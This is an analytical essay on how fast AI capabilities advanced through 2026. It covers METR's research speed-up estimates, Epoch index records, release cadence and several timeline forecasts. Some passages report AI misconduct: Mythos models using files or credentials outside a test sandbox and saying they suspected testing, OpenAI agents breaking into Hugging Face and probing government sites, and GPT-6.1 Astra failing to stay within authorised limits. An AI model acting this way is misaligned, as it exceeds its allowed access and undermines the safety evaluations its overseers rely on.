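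Other surveys give much smaller numbers. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that participants thought AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, and their speed by 3 times. METR expected speed gains to overstate gains in value, since people can do low-value work quickly. It also saw tentative reasons to doubt even the smaller figures.

METR's doubts about surveys apply to low estimates of AI's contribution as well as high ones. Also in May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which used a survey of staff to help argue that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the risk because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also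 counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was low, but based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Surveys with these flaws can't show that AI was contributing little in the spring or that it is contributing twelvefold in the autumn.

The twelvefold figure and the doubling could still both be roughly right, because research also depends on chips for experiments, and a person who writes code 12 times as fast still waits for the training run to finish. If the pace of progress rises with researchers' productivity raised to the power 0.22, then twelvefold productivity speeds progress up by 12^0.22 ≈ 1.7 times, which matches AI's factor in METR's central estimate. The exponent is an assumption, chosen here to make the numbers agree. If it is right, doubling every researcher's productivity again would add only about 17% to the pace.

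### The November records on Epoch's index

Public scores provide a check that does not depend on Anthropic's data. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra raised the record on Epoch AI's index to 174, which Epoch says is above the earlier trend.

The record would have reached about 168 by November 2026 if it had risen from GPT-5's fixed score of 150 in August 2025 at the reasoning models' trend of 14 points a year. The actual record is about 6 points higher, which puts it about five months ahead of the trend. It has risen by an average of about 19 points a year since GPT-5, between 1.3 and 1.4 times the trend rate. METR's figure for all developers is close to this, at 1.4, though it is based on a different version of the index and different dates.

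The trend of 14 points a year comes from the September edition of the index, before Epoch changed its method, so comparing it with later figures needs care. A comparison that uses only the two models whose scores are fixed avoids this problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released not quite 14 months later, scores 150, so the frontier rose nearly 18 points a year between them. The later rate of 19 points a year is hardly different. However, the earlier period includes the one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, and a forecaster who counts that jump as normal is assuming that something similar happens every year or two. Given the record since 2018, that may not be a bad assumption.

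### A jump, a steady doubling or a loop

The faster progress could be a one-off jump or a lasting change of slope. It could also come from a loop, in which better models speed up the research that produces better models, and so on. Suppose the index gained 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 in the year after it. The gains that would follow in each case are very different:

| What happened | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 | Gain in year 3 |
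|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump of 14 points, then the old pace | 29 | 15 | 15 |
| Lasting change of slope | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Loop, with the pace rising steadily from 15 | 29 | 57 | 85 |

All three rows have the same total for the year to October 2026, so the total alone can't distinguish them. A true loop might rise more sharply than the last row, or level off when it reaches a limit.

The case for a one-time jump starts with Mythos. Anthropic fitted a trend line to the scores of its own models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year, and found Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above it. Opus 4.7, a later but smaller model, was only about 1 point above. If AI had sped up all of Anthropic's work, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. A more natural explanation is that Mythos was bigger. The November record was about 6 points above trend, which would then reflect that one increase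 in size, followed by progress at the old pace. But the outside estimate of Mythos's score on Epoch's scale was only about 2 points above trend. If that estimate was right, the frontier gained another 4 points relative to the trend between April and November, which a single jump does not explain.

The unreleased models are the best evidence against a single jump. After a single jump, the measured speed-up should shrink as more ordinary months follow. A jump of 14 points, for example, gives a ratio of 1.9 after one year but only about 1.5 after two. Anthropic's and METR's estimates instead rose from at least 1.5 in September to 1.7 and then 1.9 as newer models entered the data. This pattern is suggestive at most, because it rests on a few estimates made within two months, with different sets of models and a wide interval. A second increase in size could also have produced it.

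AI progress can keep accelerating itself only if each gain in capability speeds up research by more than the next gain has become harder to find. Suppose 10 points on the index take 8 months, the pace before October 2025. If every 10 points make research 1.3 times faster and the next 10 are 1.1 times harder to get, the following steps take 6.8 months, then 5.7, and keep getting shorter. If the two numbers are swapped, the steps take 9.5 months and then 11.2, so progress slows even though AI's help keeps growing. METR's *Notes* include a July discussion by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of a paper on whether this feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

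METR looked for limits in algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments that would stop a feedback loop, and saw no significant one for the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Anthropic redacted the analysis. Finding no limit over 12 months also doesn't establish that the feedback outweighs the rising difficulty of further progress. METR concluded that there is a significant risk of further acceleration, and some forecasters shortened their timelines in response.

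On this evidence, a lasting speedup at Anthropic, partly due to AI, seems more likely than a single jump that has already ended. The evidence for a feedback loop is weaker, consisting of a few rising estimates, an automation index scored by the models it measures, and data that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

### Data that would separate the explanations

More scores would help most. By October 2027, the three rows in the table above would be 14 to 28 points apart, far more than the uncertainty in any one model's score. The comparison has to include unreleased models, or at least date them properly, because if companies start holding their best models back for longer, public scores will appear to rise more slowly while internal progress continues.

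Trends in compute efficiency would show sooner whether AI is speeding up its own development. If larger models explain the gains, the compute needed to reach a given score should keep falling at its old rate, but if AI is finding better algorithms, it should fall faster, for small models as well as large ones. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, which are among the items Anthropic removed. Outsiders would learn a good deal from even a rough version, such as the change in the rate without the methods behind it, and rivals would probably gain little.

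Timing would help identify AI as the cause. Anthropic knows when its staff first used each internal model and how much they spent on running agents, and METR had data on that spending. If progress sped up after each new model went into use, that would point to AI. The evidence would be stronger if the same thing happened at other companies, which started using their models on different dates. TasteVal's break in December 2025 fits the start of Anthropic's faster period, but a single match in timing could have many other explanations.

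Revenue is a measure of progress that doesn't depend on benchmarks, though it can mislead in the same way as combined scores. Todd notes that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI grew 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic 10 times a year throughout this period. Total growth can speed up even if neither company grows faster, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total. If Anthropic starts with a tenth of the total and the two companies keep growing at 10 and 3.5 times a year, the total grows about 4.2 times in the first year, 5.1 in the second and 6.6 in the third. Todd's test is whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it earns most of the revenue. If it does, growth for the field as a whole will have sped up.

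The largest gap in the evidence is performance on work that is hard to score. METR limits its claim to well-specified tasks, and AECI consists of tasks with checkable answers, many of them close to saturated. METR's March study of SWE-bench Verified found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written repairs that passed the benchmark's tests. Naam's comparison of benchmark horizons with results on OpenAI's and Google's own work also suggests that benchmarks can miss weaknesses in real work. In November, Epoch AI tested models against the standard it would expect of an employee, and none met it. These findings are consistent with a doubling in the pace of AECI growth, because a model can improve twice as fast and still fall short of an employee, but they make it less safe to assume that research as a whole has sped up as much as the scores have. METR thinks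 the scores could also understate the speedup, since growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

A feedback loop should eventually show up in research discoveries as well as in model scores. Cunningham and his METR colleague Nate Rush have looked for signs of one in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. These records are slow and patchy, and people can point a new model at a backlog of neglected problems, producing a burst of discoveries that later fades. A discovery rate that kept climbing after the backlog was gone would be much harder to explain as a one-off jump. Anthropic may provide evidence sooner, since McCandlish promised in November that the company would publish its own analysis of how fast its AI is progressing.

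## How often new models arrive, and how much each one adds

The speed of AI progress is the size of a typical improvement divided by the time between improvements. Progress can speed up because better models arrive more often, each one adds more, or both. Forecasters need to separate the two because a company can change its release schedule at will, but not the size of its gains.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI published GPT-3 on 28 May 2020 and released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, more than 33 months later. GPT-5 followed after 29 months and GPT-6 Astra after another 13. By then OpenAI was also selling much smaller updates as new versions. Between December 2025 and November 2026 it released seven flagship models (GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6, 6 and 6.2), 28 to 77 days apart.

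### How long a model stays on top

Epoch measured how long each model held the highest score on its index. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median one kept it for about seven weeks. The longest of these leads was o1's, at 98 days.

The Decoder's article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* treats the frequent changes of leader as a sign of much fiercer competition, which is only partly right. Epoch's September 2026 table also lists 17 changes of leader, though not exactly the same ones, and only nine of them moved the lead to a different company. In the other eight, OpenAI overtook its own model. OpenAI held the lead for 200 days from September 2024, 216 days from April 2025 and 180 days from December 2025, so rivals typically needed six or seven months to take the lead from it, rather than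 seven weeks.

Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, however small. GPT-5 Pro took the record from GPT-5 by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Refitting the scores can also change which model led. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.3 points below GPT-5.5 Pro in the edition that Epoch used to measure the leads, and 0.8 points above it in the September edition.

GPT-4 led for so long partly because it started so far ahead. It scored 126.2, against 113.0 for the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI released three months later. The frontier gained almost the same amount between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026, but in seven steps, none larger than 3.2 points. Someone who remembers the shock of GPT-4 could easily mistake these smaller steps for slower progress.

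### Cadence and step size

The table below uses Epoch AI's September table to split speed into the time between consecutive records and the points each new record added. It treats non-reasoning and reasoning records as separate groups.

| | Non-reasoning records | Reasoning records |
|---|---|---|
| Period | March 2023 to February 2025 | September 2024 to June 2026 |
| Mean time between records | 80 days | 53 days |
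| Median time between records | 40 days | 52 days |
| Mean gain per record | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |
| Median gain per record | 1.2 points | 2.2 points |

Going by the means, reasoning records came 1.5 times as often and added 1.7 times as much, so the frontier rose about 2.5 times as fast, with step size contributing slightly more than frequency. The ratio between Epoch's two fitted lines is slightly lower, 2.2, because a fitted line uses every record and not just the first and last.

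The medians are consistent with the averages on step size but not on cadence. GPT-4 held the record for 352 days, nearly half of the time that the non-reasoning records cover. From Claude 3 Opus onward, non-reasoning records came every 45 days, slightly more often than reasoning records, but still added less, at 1.4 points each. The reasoning average also includes an outlier, o1's gain of 6.0 points over o1-mini. Without it, reasoning records came every 49 days and added 1.8 points each.

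The split also depends on what counts as a record. If a model counts only when it beats the last counted one by at least 2 points, which removes most of the trivial changes, non-reasoning records came every 179 days and added 2.9 points, while reasoning records came every 84 days and added 3.6. Most of the speed-up then seems to come from more frequent records. But if the count again starts at Claude 3 Opus, non-reasoning records came every 91 days, almost as often as reasoning records.

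The steps are larger for reasoning models in all of these counts. The faster pace appears only when the count includes the year in which no model beat GPT-4, so it mostly reflects the end of that gap.

### Why counting releases misleads

The number of models released is almost useless as a measure of the speed of progress. During the year that GPT-4 led, developers released more than 50 other models that appear in Epoch's table, and none beat it. Between GPT-5.5 Pro's release on 23 April 2026 and the middle of August, the table gained about 30 models, but only Fable 5 set a record, by 0.8 points. At the end of August, after one of the industry's busiest summers, the frontier was 2 to 3 points below Epoch's trend line. The November records more than made up the shortfall.

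Many releases come from further training of an existing model. DeepSeek built V3.1 and V3.2 by continuing to train the base model behind V3. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024 and V3.2 scored 146.5 a little over 11 months later, a gain that matches the pace of the frontier in that period. One pretraining run can therefore be the basis for about a year of releases. Developers can also release one model under several names without any new training. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

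Version numbers are a marketing decision and don't reliably track capability. Anthropic's October 2024 update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept the same name but scored 4.3 points higher than the original. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 got a new number but scored 0.4 points lower than GPT-5. GPT-5.5 Instant, a model for quick replies, scored 15 points below GPT-5.5, a gap equal to about a year of progress at the frontier.

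Frequent releases can also distort the statistics. A hypothetical frontier could rise from 140 to 146 over a year through a single model that adds all 6 points on the last day, or through six models that each add 1 point, one every two months. The average of the best available score each day would be 140 in the first case and 142.5 in the second, even though both end at 146. In one version of its data, Epoch AI handles this by drawing a straight line between consecutive records and using the line's value for each day, which makes the average 143 in both cases.

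Having more contenders also creates more chances for a lucky score. Epoch's 90% interval for a recent leading model extends about 3 points either side of the estimate, implying a standard error of about 2 points. If four equally good models had independent errors of that size, the best of the four would score about 2 points too high on average, nearly as much as a typical reasoning step. The real effect is smaller because the models take many of the same tests and so share some of the error. It is still a reason to distrust a record that beats several close rivals by a point.

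Some releases mostly make existing abilities cheaper or safer, and a capability index doesn't measure either change. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) reports that OpenAI's mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the index run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, the same as September's GPT-6 Astra. Sol cost $1.01 per task and the older Astra $6.24, so the price of that level of ability fell by more than 80% in 11 weeks.

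Safety can improve in the same way. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computer meant to contain them. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, so its rate outside tests may be higher.

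### The lag between a finished model and its release

A release date shows when the public could use a model, which may be months after the developer had it working.

| Model | Earlier milestone | General release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | about 7 months |
| o3 | OpenAI announced it on 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
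| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | Anthropic gave selected users access in early April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | about 2 months |

The lags are not strictly comparable, since finishing training, announcing a model and sharing it with selected users are different milestones. The model in the last row also changed. Anthropic updated Mythos Preview to make Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The lag for autumn 2026 can only be estimated roughly. The unreleased Anthropic models that METR examined finished training between July and October, and Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. If one of them is the model behind Fable 5.2, the lag was between a few weeks and four months.

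Developers spend some of this time on safety testing. The UK's AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before release. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an even earlier check, an alignment evaluation the model had to pass before OpenAI's own staff could use it. Such a check also delays any help the model could give with research.

A constant lag between internal and public models delays the public trend without changing its slope, but a changing lag alters the slope. Suppose a company's internal models gain 14 points a year. If the lag shrinks from seven months to two over two years, the models released in that time cover 29 months of internal progress, and the public trend rises about 17 points a year. If the lag instead grows from two months to seven, the public trend rises about 11 points a year. An analyst with only public data could mistake either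 for a change in the pace of research.

### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The lag between the frontier and these models shows roughly how long only a few companies control a new ability. For each of five leading open-weight models, the table lists the first model of any kind to score at least as high in Epoch's September data.

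| Open-weight model | Release | Score | First model to reach that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

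All five come from Chinese developers. Epoch AI found that Chinese models of every kind had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Its method differs from the one used here, which is why R1 can be only a month behind o1 despite that four-month minimum. Models small enough to run on a home computer trail by more, and in its review of 2025, Epoch AI put the best of them a year or less behind the frontier.

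A lag measured in months depends on how fast the frontier is moving. An 8-point gap amounts to seven months when the frontier gains 14 points a year and five months when it gains 19. Open-weight developers could therefore seem to be catching up when the gap in ability had stayed the same. These lags also start from the public release of the leading model. If the leading company finished that model two to four months before releasing it, open-weight models trail its internal work by two to four months more.

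### The brakes of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, appeared on 3 September. It came from the company's largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It was the first OpenAI model to cross the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Semafor reported that OpenAI would at first limit it to businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems, and compared this with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. According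 to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's release pace had fallen behind its rivals'.

Later in September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that the company had paused training again and would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI did release the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol at its DevDay conference, a few weeks after Astra's launch, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi*.

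Governments also slowed the rollout of new models. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, notes that government directives forced Anthropic to pull earlier Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic later restored access to Fable 5.

These interruptions did not last long. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was on sale by mid-November and ranked above GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that paying ChatGPT users and developers got both on the same day. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), both were at the critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI widened monitoring and tightened filters instead of restricting the launch. The same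 risk level had delayed general access 11 weeks earlier, in September.

The brakes slowed OpenAI's releases, or at least coincided with a slowdown. Its flagship models came out an average of 44 days apart from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, and 69 days apart from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2. Yet by November the record on Epoch's index was about 6 points above trend, so the gain per release must have grown by more than enough to compensate.

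A short pause would be hard to see in the index. If all progress had stopped for two weeks, a frontier gaining 14 points a year would have gained about half a point less, well within the uncertainty of a single score. A delayed or shelved release has a different effect, because the developer keeps what it learned and can use it in the next model. GPT-6.1 Astra has no public score, so any improvement it made over GPT-6 Astra first appears publicly as part of GPT-6.2's gains.

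## What forecasters expected, and how to forecast the next jump

The record on Epoch's index was 174 in November 2026. Forecasters predicting the record for November 2027 can ignore the stages and extend a single trend, treat each stage as an S-curve that levels off, or assume that AI now speeds up the research that produces the next stage. People have published forecasts of all three kinds, and enough time has passed to check some of them.

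### One trend through every stage

METR's 2025 paper on time horizons is the best-known forecast that ignores stages. It fitted

log h = β₀ + β₁ × d

where h is a model's 50% time horizon and d its release date. The fitted line amounts to one doubling every seven months. It had an R² of 0.98, and METR predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month.

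Horizons kept growing exponentially, but faster than METR forecast. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of about 30 minutes. Doubling every seven months from there gives a little over two hours for February 2026, when METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval starting at 5.3 hours. The same rate gives about five hours for September 2026, when the best models could finish tasks about a working week long. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach a working month in the first half of 2027, about three years before METR's deadline. A two-parameter line can fit six years of data closely and still be too flat at the recent end, where a forecast starts.

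A forecaster using Epoch's index would also have guessed too low, but by less. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Adding 8.3 points a year, the rate before April 2024, gives about 160 for November 2026. Adding 15.5 points a year, the rate since April 2024, gives about 170, still 4 points too low, even though Epoch estimated that rate from data through December 2025.

Older forecasts based on computing trends were also too slow. *Bio Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, estimated how much computation human-level AI might need and when developers could afford it. Tom Davidson's 2023 update accounted for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* considers even 2043 somewhat late, though it finds that Cotra's guesses about the computation needed match progress since 2020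 well. A forecast can thus be about right on the computation needed and still be decades off if it underestimates how fast the inputs grow.

### Stacked S-curves

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, from February 2026, treats base models and reasoning as separate technologies, each of which takes off and then levels off. Its model of the time horizon is

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

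b(d) = σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

r(d) = σ(θ₁d + θ₂)

where σ is the logistic curve, b is the quality of the base model and r the quality of its reasoning. For models without reasoning training, r is zero. The two multiply because reasoning is of little use without a good base model. Each S-curve has an inflection point halfway to its ceiling, after which growth slows.

The paper fits this model to METR's results for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The inflection points fall on 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is a new breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. The paper does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and it presents its model as a plausible alternative to METR's, not a refutation.

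A short theorem explains how S-curves can look exponential. Multiply k of them, with inflection points spaced α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Between the first and last inflection points, log f(x) is roughly −(α/2)(k − x/α)². Its slope is k − x/α, so the growth rate drops by one unit each time a curve passes its inflection point. With three technologies, the growth rate goes from 3 units to 2, then 1, then 0. In METR's data, however, growth has sped up, with the doubling time shortening since 2024. The simple version of the theorem can't allow for that, but the full model can, by giving reasoning a steeper curve than base models.

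The statistical case for the two curves was weak from the start. The paper compares fits by their mean squared error in minutes:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| One S-curve | 27 |
| Two S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Flexible curves (splines) for base and reasoning | 512 |
| Exponentials for base and reasoning | 2,875 |

Measuring errors in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. Predicting double GPT-4's 3.5-minute horizon adds 12 to the squared error, while a 20% miss on a two-hour horizon adds 576. The last row shows that the ranking also depends on the fitting method. The two exponentials reduce to METR's curve when the reasoning term is close to zero, so a fit that minimised this error could not do much worse than 340. The paper instead fitted its two-part models to success on individual tasks, and acknowledges that this makes the comparison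 with METR's curve unfair. It also tests every curve on the same data it used for fitting.

Later results contradict the single S-curve most clearly. Its inflection point was 6 June 2025. GPT-5, released two months later, had a time horizon of a little over two hours on the tasks the paper used, which puts the curve's ceiling at about four and a half hours. GPT-5's horizon is 55% longer on METR's new task set, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives about seven hours. In the month the paper appeared, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, although the interval around that estimate extends below seven.

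The two-curve forecast held up a little longer. On METR's seven-month trend, the horizon in early July 2026 would be roughly seven hours. By then both curves were past their inflection points, so neither factor could double again, which capped the horizon below 28 hours. The cap was probably closer to 14 hours, because the base curve had been flattening for 19 months. METR had already put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more that spring, and by September the best models could do about a week's work. METR changed its tasks again in November, so the comparison is imperfect, but horizons on the newer tasks show no plateau either. Epoch's record rose from about 163 in June to 174 in November, though the method changed in between.

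The model has base models levelling off from late 2024 because scaling had become too expensive. OpenAI's loss figures, which began to fall again in 2026, contradict that. Counting the larger base models of 2026 as the breakthrough the model required would not remove the contradiction. The fit represents a pause as a ceiling, an easy mistake to make because the two look the same until the pause ends. Stacked S-curves are still useful for listing what has to go right for a trend to continue, but they are much less reliable for predicting when it will end.

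### Feedback from AI to AI research

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI automates coding and then research, causing an explosive rise in capability. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since built a mathematical model of this feedback loop. In the model, AI adds to the work of human programmers and improves the choice of experiments, which the group calls research taste. Both speed up research, which in turn produces better AI.

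In August 2026 the group published a simpler calculation alongside the full model. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up coding inside a leading company. If u − 1 keeps doubling every T months, then

months to full automation = T × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where U is the speed-up at which the company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's founder, took u = 2, T = 5 and U = 20, which gives 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months, or about May 2028. The estimate is most sensitive to the doubling time. Raising U to 32 adds four months, while cutting T to 3.5 months saves six. The full model differs in that T itself shrinks as automation advances.

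*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the group's forecasts on 10 November because of METR's finding at Anthropic. It estimates from that finding that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

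All six authors now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher expected |
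|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's speed-up per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of staff's self-reported productivity | mid-2028 |

A straight-line projection gives a rough check on the fourth row. According to Globaia, a website that charts global trends, Claude led 1% of Anthropic's research tasks in March 2026 and 26% in August. At that rate of 5 percentage points a month, the share would reach 100% around November 2027. But leading a task is not the same as fully automating it, and no part of the work was fully automated by August.

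The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from Anthropic, and several depend on METR's estimate or on the staff surveys that METR itself distrusted. The first row is also weakened by how its runs were chosen. The group ran its model many times with different settings and kept only the runs that matched METR's figure, fewer than one in 25 for Kokotajlo's settings. This is a sensible way to learn from a surprise if the model is right, but if it is wrong, the group has just selected runs whose errors happen to match. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had missed and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the expected date moved later.

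### How the forecasts fared

The group's dates have moved a long way since 2025, both earlier and later. The milestones differ, so only the direction of each change is comparable.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for AGI, with medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the old one did |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
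| August 2026 | Dates become only slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moves from about 2030 to 2027 |

The first big change, to later dates in December, happened in significant part because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it fully automated coding, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The spring revision in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed part of that change, and METR's estimate of the same quantity reversed the rest. In January 2026, Lifland's median for AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2035 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, 2026). Ten months later, he and his colleagues gave at least a 35% chance to something very similar before 2028. The speed-up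 from AI is the most important input in these models and the hardest to measure.

*Checking in on AI-2027* found in September 2025 that reality was about a month behind the AI 2027 scenario on the predictions that were easiest to verify. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's own grading put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August it was 70% to 90%. The February grading put AI's speed-up of research at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Nine months later, the group judged the speed-up to be five months ahead of schedule. Some of that change must be progress, but much of it probably comes from better access to data.

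People who expected slower progress have a mixed record. Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay had contributed forecasts to the AI 2027 project but expected its milestones to come much later. *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) argued that experiments take weeks or months whoever designs them, that companies would put consumer revenue first, and that governments would have time to intervene. Governments did intervene in 2026, forcing Anthropic to withdraw models, but METR's tentative finding of no significant bottleneck at Anthropic counts against the argument about experiments.

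Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance, and the AI that METR saw at work in October mainly assisted people, which is well short of it. The sceptics look right, though the prediction has a few months left to run. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a large underestimate. Its author had expected horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, but they turned out to be around 20 times as long, and a ratio well above 100 was plausible. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, horizons were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite.

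Large panels have underestimated progress too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. An AI did so in July 2025. In the institute's spring 2026 panel, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The panel's definition of AGI is demanding, since AI must outperform all but the top 10% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. But the institute still says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

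These forecasts tended to be too low when a program could score the result, and were more often too high when success meant AI doing a job unsupervised. Even Naam, a critic of benchmark trends, calls many of the same forecasters' predictions "stunningly accurate". Epoch's index is based on scored tests, so the record suggests that an unsure forecaster should lean high when predicting it.

### Smooth or sudden progress

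Long before reasoning models appeared, forecasters disagreed about whether AI would advance in jumps. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that a slightly worse version of any transformative AI would come first and already have large effects. He therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, thought that crucial abilities could arrive abruptly, much as human intelligence had far larger effects than its gradual evolution would suggest.

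Christiano and Yudkowsky found few predictions on which they clearly differed, but one was about the Mathematical Olympiad. In early 2022 Christiano put the chance of an AI earning gold by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. An AI did earn gold by then, so someone who started out undecided between their views should now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one. The update is small because both men thought the event unlikely.

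Smooth progress can still be very fast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi says Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Such an event in 2027 would come before any four-year doubling of world output, which would be hard to reconcile with Christiano's older forecast. thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns that with exponential growth, small differences in acceleration lead to very different dates.

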